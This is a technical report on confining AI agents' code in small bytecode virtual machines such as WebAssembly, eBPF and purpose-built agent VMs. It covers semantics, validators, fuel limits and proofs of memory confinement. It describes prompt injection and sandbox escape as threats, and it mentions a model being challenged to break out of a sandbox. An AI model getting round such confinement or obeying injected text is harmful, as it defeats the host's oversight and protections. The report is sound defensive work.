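# Formal verification and auditing of small bytecode virtual machines that confine software agents

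## What a small bytecode virtual machine is and what it can confine

A bytecode virtual machine is a program that runs other programs written in bytecode, which are instructions for a machine that exists only in software and is simpler than a physical processor. Java and Python both work this way, mostly for convenience, but the design is also useful for security. If none of the machine's instructions can open a file, neither can a program written in them. People who run AI agents (language models that write and execute code to carry out a task) use this property to keep an agent's code away from the rest of the computer. One can test or audit whether a particular machine has this property or, with more work, prove that it does.

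In this report, "virtual machine" (VM) means only the software that checks and runs bytecode, although the term also commonly refers to an emulated computer with its own operating system. The untrusted program inside the VM is the guest, and the software that runs it is the host. A guest that could only calculate would be of little use, so most hosts provide host functions, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. These functions are the guest's only intended way to affect anything outside the VM. A sandbox escape is a fault that lets the guest read, write or act beyond the limits set for it.

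Three such machines are in wide use and supply most of the evidence on how well the idea works.

WebAssembly is a bytecode format that web browsers run at close to the speed of ordinary compiled code. Other software can embed it too. Its specification, from the web standards body W3C (2025), lets programs access their surroundings only through functions that the host supplies.

eBPF lets programs run inside the kernel of Linux, the core of the operating system, where they handle network traffic, monitoring and security rules. Linux checks each program before running it and, according to the *eBPF Documentation*, by default accepts programs only from privileged processes.

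The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) runs smart contracts, which are small programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain, and every node of the network must get the same result from the same bytecode. According to Ethereum's guide, *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)*, each operation uses some "gas", which the sender of a transaction supplies in a limited amount.

### One program, from source to result

The documentation of Monty, an experimental Python interpreter that the company Pydantic makes for code written by language models, contains a program of two lines. The first line calls a function named get_data with the argument 3 and keeps the answer. The second line doubles it. A compiler might turn this into the following bytecode for a stack machine, which keeps its working values in a pile and operates on the topmost ones:

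```
push 3
call get_data
push 2
multiply
halt
```

Understanding what this list of instructions does requires the machine's semantics, an exact account of how each instruction changes the machine's state. For example, "multiply" would replace the top two values on the stack with their product, with a rule for products too large to fit. Semantics are called mechanised when they are written in a form that a proof tool can process.

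WebAssembly decodes, validates and then executes such a program. Decoding turns raw bytes into instructions and fails on bytes that don't represent an instruction. The validator, which accepts or rejects bytecode before it runs (Linux calls its own "the verifier"), then examines the whole program to confirm that "multiply" will always find two numbers on the stack, that jumps lead only to permitted places and that the call to get_data passes an argument of the declared type. A validator is sound if everything it accepts has the property it is meant to guarantee. Because the validator checks the bytecode itself, the host doesn't need to trust the compiler that produced it.

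Some checks can happen only while the program runs. A program may compute a memory address from data that has just arrived, so WebAssembly checks each access against the current size of the memory. An out-of-bounds access causes a trap, which stops the guest immediately and which the guest cannot intercept. To stop endless loops, many machines use fuel, a counter that each executed instruction reduces and that stops the guest at zero. The EVM's gas is a form of fuel in which the amount used depends on the operation. Putting a value on the stack uses 3 units, while writing to a new slot of permanent storage uses 22,100. Monty can limit running time instead, and its documentation includes an example in which a 20-millisecond limit stops an endless loop.

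At the second instruction, the guest needs something from outside, so Monty pauses and passes the host a function name and the number 3. The host runs its own code, perhaps a database query, and returns 21. The guest then resumes and finishes with 42. The host's code must make any check on the request itself during that pause. The validator has established that 3 is a number, but not that the database's owner wants this guest to see record 3. W3C leaves such decisions to whoever embeds the machine.

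Designers can shift the work between these stages. eBPF does as much as possible before the run. According to eBPF Docs, a program that has passed verification needs no slow run-time checks and runs at native speed. The verifier must therefore work out in advance where every memory access can land and whether every loop ends, and it rejects programs for which it cannot determine this. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (Bochkov, 2026) describes a calculating machine for language models that instead checks programs as they run. It has 16 registers and 256 memory cells, checks the relevant registers, addresses and jump targets at each instruction, and stops after 1,024 steps.

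An interpreter executes bytecode by carrying out each instruction in turn. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler instead translates the bytecode into machine code while the program is running, using lowering rules that each replace an intermediate operation with machine instructions. The compiled code runs much faster, but a wrong lowering rule can undo a check that the bytecode semantics require.

### Why the host treats an agent's code as hostile

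A language model can cause harm by mistake. Kizito (2026), in *Turn*, gives the example of a program that holds a secret access key as ordinary text. If a model mistakenly writes an instruction to print that text, it leaks the key.

The other reason is that text the model has read may steer it. An agent works through web pages, emails and other people's source code, any of which can contain sentences written to look like instructions. This is called prompt injection, and no one has a dependable defence against it. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). OWASP's latest list of risks to language-model applications puts it first (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). As the article's title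 indicates, the ranking reflects how exposed these systems are more than how much damage has been done. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urges sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents, as Mascellino (2026) reported in August in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do, assumes a worst-case guest. The guest may be any sequence of bytes, including one written by somebody who has studied the VM's source code. The attacker also chooses the data the guest works on, but does not control the host, the operating system or the processor. The VM should protect the host's secrets, data, time and memory against such a guest. Because the model assumes the worst, the same protections apply whether bad code comes from an honest mistake or a planted instruction.

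This confinement does not prevent two kinds of harm. First, a guest with permission to send email can send a harmful one without escaping the virtual machine. The *eBPF Documentation* similarly describes the verifier as checking that programs are safe to run, not inspecting what they do. Second, a guest may obtain secrets through side channels, such as how long an operation takes on shared hardware. W3C warns that WebAssembly is potentially vulnerable to these and leaves the countermeasures to the host.

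### Machines built for agents

Kizito's Turn is a programming language for agents, with a compiler and a stack-based bytecode VM written in Rust. One of its instructions sends a prompt to a language model and checks the form of the answer before the program can use it. Others start further agents, pass messages between them or save the whole state of a run to disk. GrantIdentity is the instruction that matters for confinement. A program that needs the payment service Stripe, for example, uses GrantIdentity to request access and receives a handle containing only the word "stripe". The program cannot convert the handle to text or print it. When the program makes a web request with the handle, the host looks up the real key and attaches it to the request, so the key never enters the guest's memory.

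Kizito supports this with four tests from a suite of 105, all of which pass, and lists mechanical verification of parts of the compiler and VM as future work. The four tests cover how the handle prints, what the guest's memory holds and two smaller points. They are fixed cases and leave some questions open. For example, Turn keeps its keys in the host's environment variables, and its standard library has a function that reads environment variables for programs with the right permission. An auditor would want to know what stops that function from reading the keys.

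Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, avoided designing a new machine by running an existing language inside an existing virtual machine. MicroPython is a small version of Python for microcontrollers. Willison had a coding agent compile it into a 362-kilobyte WebAssembly file, which runs on Wasmtime, a WebAssembly engine whose defects come up in a later section. MicroPython reads the confined agent's Python code as data and itself runs inside the WebAssembly sandbox. Even if MicroPython has many bugs, their effects should stay inside that sandbox.

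The same goes for the 78 lines of C that connect the interpreter to the host functions. Willison, who is not a C programmer, read them, had two models explain them and judged that a flaw could at worst cause a failed run. That is true of memory errors if Wasmtime works correctly, because the C code also runs as WebAssembly, but it does not cover the host functions themselves. Willison also put a language model, GPT-5.5, in the sandbox and challenged it to break out. It had not succeeded, but Willison still labels the package an alpha release and does not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. Monty has no second layer of this kind. Its interpreter runs inside the host's process and is itself the barrier, so a bug in it could let code escape.

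Most agents run in something other than a small bytecode machine. A container is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system isolates; they run native machine code and share a kernel with the rest of the computer. A hardware virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps isolate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names Docker containers as the most common way to isolate agents' code, and describes a service that instead starts a small hardware virtual machine in under 200 milliseconds. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that some, including Pi and OpenCode, had no built-in sandbox in July 2026. Containers and hardware virtual machines run existing compilers and test suites unchanged, which coding agents need and a small bytecode machine cannot offer. The bytecode machine's advantage is in its initial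 permissions. An ordinary process inherits its user's permissions unless someone removes them, whereas a WebAssembly program starts with none and gains only what the host grants, as WASI's *Security* explains (WASI is a standard set of host functions for WebAssembly). The choice is not always exclusive, since Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presents one sandbox design in three versions, built on WebAssembly, Apple's containers and the emulator QEMU.

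### What testing, auditing and proof can each show

Testing means running the machine on chosen inputs and checking the results. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had a coding agent test Monty's limits on time, memory and recursion, and all of them appeared to work. Tests like these take little effort and often find faults, but they cannot cover every input. An instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of operands, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

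An auditor reads the code and the design, looking for what is wrong or missing. Audits can find faults that the tests don't cover, including faults in the specification itself. For example, a file-reading function may do exactly what its specification requires and still follow a link out of its folder. But faults may remain even when an audit finds none.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a description of the machine has a stated property for every program and every input. The other methods do not provide this guarantee for every case. The proof covers only the property stated, so proving that guests never write outside their memory does not rule out reads outside it. It also covers only the machine as described, so a proof about the semantics does not by itself cover the software that implements them. Extending it to that software requires a refinement proof, which shows that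 an implementation does only what the more abstract specification allows.

Much of this work uses two kinds of tool. One is the SMT solver, which decides automatically whether logical formulas about numbers or bits can be satisfied. Suppose a VM lets a guest read 8 bytes at address *a* if *a* + 8 ≤ *size*, in 32-bit arithmetic. An auditor can use the solver to search for values that pass this check even though the read goes outside the memory. It will find some, such as *a* = 2³² − 4, where the sum wraps round to 4 and the check passes. If the programmer instead writes *a* ≤ *size* − 8 and ensures that *size* is at least 8, the solver will show that no such values exist, which proves the check safe for every address.

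Solvers are less effective on statements about program runs of any length, and may not give an answer in reasonable time. People prove such statements with a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and the assistant checks every step. WebAssembly suits this work unusually well because its official standard has included a complete formal semantics from the start, according to WebAssembly's *SpecTec has been adopted* (2025).

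Every proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. For a proof about an interpreter, the trusted base typically includes the proof checker, the compiler that built the interpreter, the host functions, the operating system and the processor. It also includes the formal statement of the property, because no tool can confirm that the statement matches what people wanted.

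### Why small size helps, and where it stops helping

A proof of confinement usually proceeds one instruction at a time. It shows that no single instruction, starting from any permitted state, can lead outside the limits, and it follows by induction that no sequence of instructions can. The example machine in the next section has nine instructions, so the central argument has nine cases. Each further instruction adds a case to the proof, a rule to the specification and more code for the auditor to read. Established machines tend to grow. Version 3.0 of the WebAssembly standard, announced in September 2025, added garbage collection and let one module use several memories (WebAssembly, 2025).

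The instruction set may be the smallest part of the system. An interpreter for nine instructions can be a loop with nine branches. A JIT compiler for the same nine has to choose machine instructions and assign registers for each type of processor it supports, and it may remove checks that its analysis finds unnecessary. This can take many thousands of lines of code, and an error in any of them may break a guarantee that holds for the bytecode.

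Host functions have a similar effect. Bochkov's machine has no operations for files, networks or the command line, so a guest can misuse little but can also do little besides calculate. Bochkov adds that this is no substitute for a formal security audit. An agent that has to read files needs a host function, and that function relies on the rules for resolving paths and links, the file system and the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, function calls are a main way to extend what eBPF programs can do, and developers should think through the safety of each function they make available. The verifier guarantees that the guest calls a function with valid arguments, but the people who wrote the function are responsible for what it does with them.

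## Writing down what each instruction does

The worked example from here on is a hypothetical machine. It calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 255, the range that fits in one byte. Arithmetic is modulo 256, so 255 + 1 gives 0. The machine has 64 memory cells, numbered 0 to 63, and a stack that holds at most 8 values. Each instruction it executes uses one unit of fuel. The machine has nine instructions, and the last column of the table lists the conditions under which each one traps (stops the guest).

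| Instruction | Effect | Traps if |
|---|---|---|
| PUSH n | puts the number n on the stack | the stack already holds 8 values |
| ADD | replaces the top two values with their sum, modulo 256 | the stack holds fewer than two values |
| AND | replaces the top two values with their bitwise AND | the stack holds fewer than two values |
| LOAD | takes an address off the stack and puts the content of that cell there | the stack is empty or the address is above 63 |
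| STORE | takes an address and then a value off the stack, and writes the value to that cell | the stack holds fewer than two values or the address is above 63 |
| JMP t | continues at instruction t | (see below) |
| JZ t | takes a value off the stack and continues at instruction t if it is 0, otherwise at the next instruction | the stack is empty |
| CALL h | takes a value off the stack, passes it to host function h and puts the answer on the stack | the stack is empty or the host offers no function h |
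| HALT | ends the run normally | never |

Bitwise AND compares two numbers bit by bit and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. It is useful for addresses because the AND of any value and 63 is a number from 0 to 63.

The machine's state consists of the program counter (the number of the next instruction, counting from 0), the stack, the memory and the remaining fuel. The program is not part of the state, since no instruction can change it.

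### Rules for a single step

A small-step semantics describes a run as a series of steps from one state to the next. In the rules below, a state is (pc, stack, M, f), where pc is the program counter, M the memory and f the fuel. The top of the stack is on the left, s is the rest of the stack, and M[a] is the content of memory cell a.

```
ADD    (pc, b·a·s, M, f)  →  (pc+1, c·s, M, f−1)      where c = (a + b) mod 256
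       fewer than two values on the stack  →  trap

LOAD   (pc, a·s, M, f)    →  (pc+1, M[a]·s, M, f−1)   if a ≤ 63
       (pc, a·s, M, f)    →  trap                     if a > 63
       empty stack        →  trap

JZ t   (pc, 0·s, M, f)    →  (t, s, M, f−1)
       (pc, a·s, M, f)    →  (pc+1, s, M, f−1)        if a ≠ 0
       empty stack        →  trap
```

Before applying any of these rules, the machine checks the fuel and ends the run as "out of fuel" if none is left. It then looks up the instruction numbered pc and traps if that instruction does not exist. This check covers both running past the last instruction and jumping to a nonexistent one, so JMP and JZ need no separate rule for bad targets.

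Take the program PUSH 200, PUSH 100, ADD, LOAD, with 10 units of fuel and the number 7 in cell 44. Each line shows the state after the instruction on the left:

```
              pc   stack       fuel
(start)       0    empty       10
PUSH 200      1    200         9
PUSH 100      2    100, 200    8
ADD           3    44          7
LOAD          4    7           6
```

The sum of 200 and 100 is 300, which wraps to 44. That is a valid address, so LOAD succeeds. (The next step traps unless a fifth instruction, such as HALT, follows.)

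Suppose someone implements this machine on an ordinary processor, whose registers hold 32 or 64 bits. The number 300 fits in a register and stays there unless the implementer adds an operation that cuts it down to 8 bits. If LOAD compares 300 with the limit, the guest traps when it should have continued, which is wrong but harmless to the host. But the check might compare only the lowest 8 bits, which equal 44, and pass, while the load uses the whole register. The guest then reads 237 cells beyond the end of its memory, where the host may keep its own data. The same can happen if an optimising compiler works out that the address must be 44, as the rules require, and removes the check as unnecessary. *Utilising and Scaling the WebAssembly Semantics* (Ahmed, Rossberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that mistakes in choosing machine instructions have caused serious vulnerabilities in real systems.

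A result of 300 is wrong only because the rule for ADD includes the words "mod 256". Without them, different implementers could wrap the sum, trap, or cap it at 255, and each could defend the choice.

The order of the checks matters too. Suppose the fuel has run out just as the guest reaches a LOAD with address 200. Under the rules above, the run ends as "out of fuel", but an implementation that checks the address first reports a trap. A host that grants more fuel to guests that run out and discards guests that trap would treat the same program differently depending on the implementation. With CALL, the order can also have effects outside the machine. An implementation that runs the host function before checking the fuel may send an email for a guest that should already have stopped.

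A semantics can also leave a result open on purpose. In the example machine, the answer to CALL may be any number from 0 to 255, because the rules do not describe what the host does, except to require that it leave the guest's memory and the rest of its stack alone. *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (Watt 2018) treats WebAssembly's host functions in much the same way. It lists two other sources of variation in the language at the time: a request for more memory could fail unpredictably, and the bit pattern of the floating-point value "not a number" was not fixed. Browsers can accept this variation, but a blockchain needs every computer to get the same result. Version 3.0 of the standard therefore includes a deterministic profile, which gives a default behaviour to every instruction whose result could otherwise vary (Rossberg 2025).

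### Prose, interpreters and mechanised rules

The table of instructions above is a specification in prose. Anyone can read it, but prose easily leaves cases undefined without the reader noticing. The blog post *Formalising a Simple Virtual Machine* starts from a similar table for a machine with 16-bit values. That table does not specify what happens when an address lies outside the memory, or whether the stack can ever be full. The post then redefines the machine in Whiley, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where such questions need an answer. ADD, for example, halts the machine if the stack holds fewer than two values and otherwise wraps the sum modulo 65,536. Without the wrap, the verifier would have reported a possible overflow.

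The verifier cannot check whether the definitions describe the machine the author intended. In the post, ADD on an almost empty stack halts with the exit code for stack underflow, while POP on an empty stack halts with the code for stack overflow. The overflow code looks like a slip, but nothing in the definitions contradicts it.

Another option is a reference interpreter, a program whose behaviour counts as the definition. It produces a result in every case, and developers can compare their own implementations against it. But some results may be unintended. Python's integers have no fixed size, so a Python interpreter for the example machine would compute 300 if its author forgot to wrap the result, and every other implementation would have to reproduce the mistake. An interpreter also produces one result where the designers may have meant to allow several.

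A mechanised semantics writes the same kind of step rules in a proof assistant, which checks that they are well formed. The rules can be short. Watt's mechanisation of the WebAssembly draft in Isabelle came to about 11,000 lines, of which only about 700 were the specification. The rest was mostly proofs, plus an interpreter and a type checker. The draft's 171 instruction codes were variants of 28 basic operations, which Watt covered with 65 step rules.

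WebAssembly's rules look slightly different from those of the example machine because they have no separate stack. Values on the stack appear as constants at the front of the remaining code, and each step rewrites that code. An addition shortens it, while a jump back to the start of a loop restores the loop's full code. In Watt's first example, a program pushes 4, 2 and 1 and then adds twice. The first step turns it into a program that pushes 4 and 3 and adds once, and the second leaves 7.

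Watt and others later extended this work into two mechanisations of the official standard, WasmCert-Isabelle and WasmCert-Coq (now also called WasmCert-Rocq). In 2021, according to *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0* by Watt, Rao and colleagues, WasmCert-Isabelle left arithmetic and the decoding of raw bytes to unverified code, so its users had to trust that 32-bit addition wrapped correctly. WasmCert-Coq took its arithmetic from CompCert, a verified C compiler, and included proofs that some of CompCert's integer operations matched the standard.

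### Checking the rules themselves

If the rules for the example machine are wrong, a proof based on them is about a different machine. One way to check the rules is to prove simple properties that should hold: the memory always has 64 cells, the stack never holds more than 8 values, each completed step uses exactly one unit of fuel, and every state in which the run has not ended has a next step. If the rule for LOAD with an address above 63 were missing, the proof of the last property would fail at a state with LOAD next and 200 on the stack, because no rule would apply there.

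Such theorems can hold even when a rule is wrong. All of them would still hold if the rule for ADD had 128 in place of 256. A test that adds 100 and 50 and expects 150 would expose the error, since the faulty rule gives 22. The program traced earlier would not, because 300 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by either 256 or 128. Participants in the seminar that Ahmed and colleagues describe proposed deliberately adding such faults to the WebAssembly specification to find out whether the existing tests detect them.

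Rules of this form describe which steps are allowed, but they are not a program, so they can't be tested by running them directly. The WasmCert developers therefore wrote interpreters and proved that they follow the rules. They could then run the interpreters on WebAssembly's official conformance tests, which specify, for example, that a call must return a certain value or that a module must fail validation. Watt and colleagues report that WasmCert-Isabelle's interpreter passed all of the roughly 17,810 tests for version 1.0.

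The tests can catch crashes that the proof allows. Trela points out that the soundness proof for WasmRef-Isabelle, a faster interpreter built on WasmCert-Isabelle, covers only runs that finish without a crash. An interpreter that crashed on every program would satisfy it.

Developers can also run the verified interpreter and an ordinary engine on many randomly generated programs and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one of the two implementations is wrong. The Wasmtime team adopted WasmRef-Isabelle for this purpose, according to Trela, and runs it in its automated testing.

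WasmCert-Coq shows why proofs and tests are both needed. *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation* (Rao, 2025) describes two mistakes in its mechanised type system that survived the soundness proofs and were found only by testing. One concerned an instruction that jumps to one of several places. Version 2.0 of the standard had relaxed the instruction's typing rule, but Rao misread the change and made the same mistake in both the rule and the program that checks it. Because the two still matched, the proof that they agreed succeeded.

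Most of the faults that testing found were in the parts without proofs. One fault was that the decoder swapped the two numbers that a certain call instruction carries, so valid programs behaved incorrectly. The binary format stores these numbers in the opposite order from the formal notation. After Rao fixed the faults, the interpreter passed the whole version 2.0 core test suite, which leaves out the vector instructions, in under two minutes.

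### Errors in the WebAssembly specification

WebAssembly's designers had written their formal rules on paper. When Watt put the draft into Isabelle and tried to prove type soundness (roughly, that a validated program never reaches a state the rules do not cover), he found several errors, some of which made the property false. Watt mentions in *Mechanising WebAssembly* that there was a trivial counterexample to the draft's claim that a validated, unfinished program can always take another step. The specification also uses bookkeeping instructions to track the loops and calls in progress. A trap inside one of them has to stop the surrounding code too, but the draft's rules did not pass traps outwards properly. Watt found another error when he modelled the interface to the host, which the designers' original paper had not formalised. The designers corrected the draft before publishing the standard.

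In version 1.0, the rule for setting up a module is circular because the new state depends on the starting values of the module's variables, and the rule computes those values in the new state. This makes the rule awkward to mechanise, but the designers made it circular deliberately and left implementers to find a workable order. Watt and colleagues mechanised both the circular rule and a non-circular procedure, and proved in Isabelle that the two are equivalent.

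Version 2.0 almost doubled the number of instructions, and Rao lists five errors in its specification that the work on WasmCert-Coq uncovered. Three of them made validation too strict. One rule, if taken literally, invalidated every list of functions that a module loads into a table at start-up, which an independent contributor to the standard noticed at the same time. Another rule, for sequences of instructions, wrongly rejected certain empty blocks. The third error was that the rules did not consistently pass along the record of which functions a module may hand out as references. An engine that followed these rules exactly would have rejected valid programs, which is inconvenient but does not let a guest escape.

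The remaining two errors were in the appendix that states the soundness property. It omitted a rule that other definitions relied on, and it assumed that a memory's size never changes, although WebAssembly has an instruction that enlarges it. The assumption about memory is more relevant to confinement, because the size determines which accesses are in bounds. Correcting it also forced Rao to rework much of the soundness proof.

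### Generating the specification from one source

Some of these errors came from having so much to copy. According to *Wasm SpecTec* (Breitner, Lindley and colleagues, 2023), each new WebAssembly feature required formal rules, a prose description, an addition to the reference interpreter and a set of tests. People wrote all four by hand, and the WasmCert teams then translated the rules again for their proof assistants. *Updating WasmCert-Isabelle to WebAssembly 2.0* (Kalkauskas, 2025) reports that the update affected most of the mechanisation. Rao, Radziuk and Watt (2025), in *Progressful Interpreters for Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation*, saved some of this work by merging the interpreter with the proofs about it, but the rules still had to be translated.

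SpecTec is a language for writing the rules once, in plain text, and a set of tools that generate the other documents from them. The tools first check the rules for consistency and report errors such as a missing function argument. For some outputs, they then convert the rules into ordered steps. WebAssembly's rule for operations on two numbers, for example, has one case in which the operation yields a result *c* and another in which it yields nothing, as with division by zero. Both cases are equations in the rules. SpecTec detects that the equation containing *c* introduces a new name and translates it as "let *c* be the result", while the other becomes a test that leads to a trap. The tools generate both the English description and a working interpreter from these steps, so running the interpreter on the test suite also checks the English text, which nobody could test before.

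In 2023, the interpreter passed all 23,778 applicable tests for version 2.0, without the vector instructions. *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024) reported a fuller evaluation, in which version 2.0 was written in SpecTec and again passed every applicable test. SpecTec also detected errors that people had already found and corrected in the specification, and it revealed ten new errors in five proposals that were ready for the next version of the standard. The new errors are stronger evidence of SpecTec's usefulness because they had gone unnoticed in the manual process.

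The group that maintains WebAssembly voted to adopt SpecTec in March 2025, and version 3.0, released that September, was the first version produced with it. According to WebAssembly's announcement, SpecTec's interpreter still relied on the older reference interpreter for decoding and validation at the time of the vote, so passing the tests supported only the rules for execution. The section on numeric operations was also still written by hand, with plans to convert it after version 3.0. That section defines what addition does when the sum is too large. In the example machine, the equivalent rule determines whether the result is 44 or 300.

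SpecTec can also generate definitions for Rocq, which would save the WasmCert teams from translating the specification by hand. In March 2025, its developers could prove soundness from these definitions only for the features of version 1.0. Ahmed and colleagues still called the generator a prototype that June, while the handwritten WasmCert-Rocq already covered version 2.0 and one later addition. Imperial College London, where part of the team works, now reports soundness proofs from the generated definitions for versions 1.0 and 2.0, but none for version 3.0, which has a much richer type system.

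Using a single source removes a check. When people wrote the prose and the formal rules separately, a disagreement between them was a sign that one was wrong. Now a mistake in the source appears in every document, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. SpecTec's developers are also working on generating tests from the same source. Such tests can show that an engine departs from the specification, but handwritten tests are still needed to show that the specification departs from what its designers wanted.

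*P4-SpecTec* (2026) adapts the approach to P4, a language for programming network equipment, and compares it with ESMeta, a tool for JavaScript that works in the opposite direction. ESMeta converts the existing English specification into algorithms that a computer can run, so the standard's writers can keep writing prose. *SpecTrum* (2026) uses the P4 version to test the programs that Ethereum's computers run to agree on the state of the blockchain. One of its rules compares three times one balance with twice another. Such products have no upper limit in mathematics, but 64-bit numbers do, so the rule includes an extra condition, marked as inserted, that the total balance is at most half the largest 64-bit number.

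## Stating the guarantee and proving it

People use "safe" for at least six properties of a guest program: it touches only its own memory, runs only its own instructions, calls only permitted host functions, stops within a set time, keeps secrets out of public outputs, and computes the right answer. A program can have any of these properties without having all the others, so each needs its own statement.

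In the statements below, σ₀ is a starting state, with the program counter at 0, an empty stack, any memory contents and F units of fuel. σ → σ′ means that one step leads from state σ to state σ′, and σ →* σ′ means that zero or more steps do. The program has n instructions, and H is the set of host functions that the host permits. T is a record of every cell number that the guest's LOAD and STORE instructions have accessed so far. T is needed to state confinement, but a real machine wouldn't keep it. out(M) is the list of values that a run starting with memory M passes to host functions whose input is public, assuming that the host's answers don't vary between runs.

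| Property | Statement | A program that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory confinement | if σ₀ →* σ, then T(σ) ⊆ {0, …, 63} | PUSH 200, LOAD, HALT |
| Control flow stays in the program | if σ₀ →* σ → σ′, then pc(σ) < n | JMP 9 |
| Permitted host functions only | if σ₀ →* σ → σ′ by CALL h, then h ∈ H | PUSH 5, CALL 7, HALT, where H = {1} |
| Bounded running time | if a run from σ₀ takes k steps, then k ≤ F | JMP 0 |
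| No flow of secrets to public outputs (noninterference) | if M₁ and M₂ differ only in secret cells, then out(M₁) = out(M₂) | PUSH 0, LOAD, CALL 1, HALT, where cell 0 is secret |
| Functional correctness (here, of a doubling program) | every run from memory M halts with 2 · M[0] mod 256 in cell 1 | HALT |

The first four programs do harm only on a machine that lacks the relevant check. The program PUSH 200, LOAD, HALT reads a cell belonging to the host if there is no bounds check, even though it halts after three steps and never leaves its own code. JMP 0 never touches memory, but it runs forever on a machine without fuel. On the complete machine, the first three programs trap and the fourth runs out of fuel.

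The last two programs violate their properties even on the complete machine. The fifth publishes the secret by reading its own memory and calling a permitted function. The sixth has all the other properties because it does nothing. A correct doubling program would be PUSH 0, LOAD, PUSH 0, LOAD, ADD, PUSH 1, STORE, HALT. If cell 0 is secret and the host publishes cell 1, this program leaks because its correct output is double the secret.

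A designer can therefore prove the first four properties once, for the machine and all its programs, but the other two require an analysis of each program. *CHC-based Automated Verification of WebAssembly Programs* (Yagi, Sakayori and Kobayashi, 2026) describes a tool that automatically checks a limited form of functional correctness. The tool treats a failed assertion as an instruction that the program should never reach, translates the program into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for a proof that no run reaches that instruction. The method does not model out-of-bounds accesses, so a program that passes may still trap. The method's soundness is still a conjecture.

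### Proving memory confinement

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. It shows that the following two claims hold in the starting state and that every step preserves them:

- (a) Every value on the stack and in memory is a whole number from 0 to 255.
- (b) T ⊆ {0, …, 63}.

Claim (b) is confinement. Its proof also needs claim (a) because the bounds check, a ≤ 63, excludes only addresses that are too large, so an address of −1 would pass.

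**Base case.** In σ₀ the stack is empty, each memory cell contains one byte and T is empty, so both claims hold.

**LOAD.** Suppose both claims hold in σ and the next instruction is LOAD. If the step succeeds, it has this form:

```
before   (pc,   a·s,    M, f)      record T
after    (pc+1, M[a]·s, M, f−1)    record T ∪ {a}
```

The rule for LOAD allows this step only if a ≤ 63. By (a), a is a whole number and at least 0, so it is between 0 and 63, and (b) still holds. The only new value on the stack is M[a], which came from memory and is therefore between 0 and 255. If a is above 63 or the stack is empty, the guest traps, so there is no next state and nothing to prove.

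**JZ** removes a value from the stack and changes the program counter. Removing a value cannot make (a) false, and T stays the same. This holds whether or not the guest jumps, and for any target, because neither claim involves the program counter. If the target does not exist, the next step traps.

The remaining cases are similar. STORE has the same bounds check as LOAD, ADD wraps to keep its result below 256, and the AND of two bytes is a byte. The PUSH case assumes that the decoder supplies a number that fits in one byte. The CALL case assumes that the host returns such a number and leaves the guest's memory unchanged, so the host functions are part of the trusted base.

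Now remove the bounds check, so that LOAD accepts any address. A proof assistant would stop in the LOAD case with this gap:

```
known     0 ≤ a ≤ 255   and   T ⊆ {0, …, 63}
to show   T ∪ {a} ⊆ {0, …, 63}
```

Any address from 64 to 255 is a counterexample, and the program PUSH 200, LOAD produces one. A proof can also fail when the property is true. An attempt to prove (b) without (a) would fail at the LOAD case even with the bounds check in place, because nothing would rule out an address of −1. No run produces that address, so the remedy is to strengthen the claim and leave the machine as it is.

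A program could also be safe without the check if it applied PUSH 63, AND to every address just before using it. The proof would then depend on control flow, because a jump straight to the LOAD would skip the AND. It would have to establish what is on top of the stack at each point in the program and show that no jump lands on the AND or the LOAD.

### Progress, preservation and type soundness

The part of the proof that shows that each instruction keeps the claims true is called preservation. It usually comes with a second theorem, progress, which states that every permitted state is either finished or has a next step. For the example machine, progress is easy to prove because the instruction table gives a result for every case, including a trap whenever the stack is too short.

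WebAssembly's rules don't define a result for many cases. The rule for adding integers applies only if two integers are on the stack, and no other rule covers that addition. A program that reached the addition without them would be stuck, and engines might then do anything. The validator is supposed to prevent this by working out a type for every piece of code. Integer addition, for instance, has the type of code that takes two integers off the stack and leaves one. A program that pushes an integer and a floating-point number and then adds them as integers has no type, so the validator rejects it.

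Watt and colleagues prove preservation and progress for WebAssembly 1.0 in WasmCert. Preservation means that when a well-typed program takes a step, the remaining program has the same type. Progress means that a well-typed program has finished, has trapped or can take another step. The validator establishes that the program is well typed at the start. By preservation it stays well typed, and by progress it never gets stuck. Type soundness follows, meaning that a valid program runs forever, traps or ends with values of the declared types.

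The proof of preservation has a case for each step rule, like the proof for the example machine, while the proof of progress has a case for each typing rule. Progress is difficult to prove for pieces of code inside a loop, because a piece may consist of a jump to somewhere outside itself, and such a piece cannot take a step alone. Watt and colleagues exclude such pieces from the main induction, along with those that return from a function, and prove separately that a complete program never takes either form.

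Version 1.0 also has a stronger preservation property than the 2017 draft. A step must not change the type of an existing global variable or remove any state that functions share, even if the running code would remain well typed. Without this requirement, one function could invalidate the assumptions under which another was validated.

In practice, according to WebAssembly's *Type Soundness*, a valid program reads and writes only locations it defines itself, such as its variables and memory, and has no undefined behaviour. A later version of the page lists throwing an exception as another permitted outcome.

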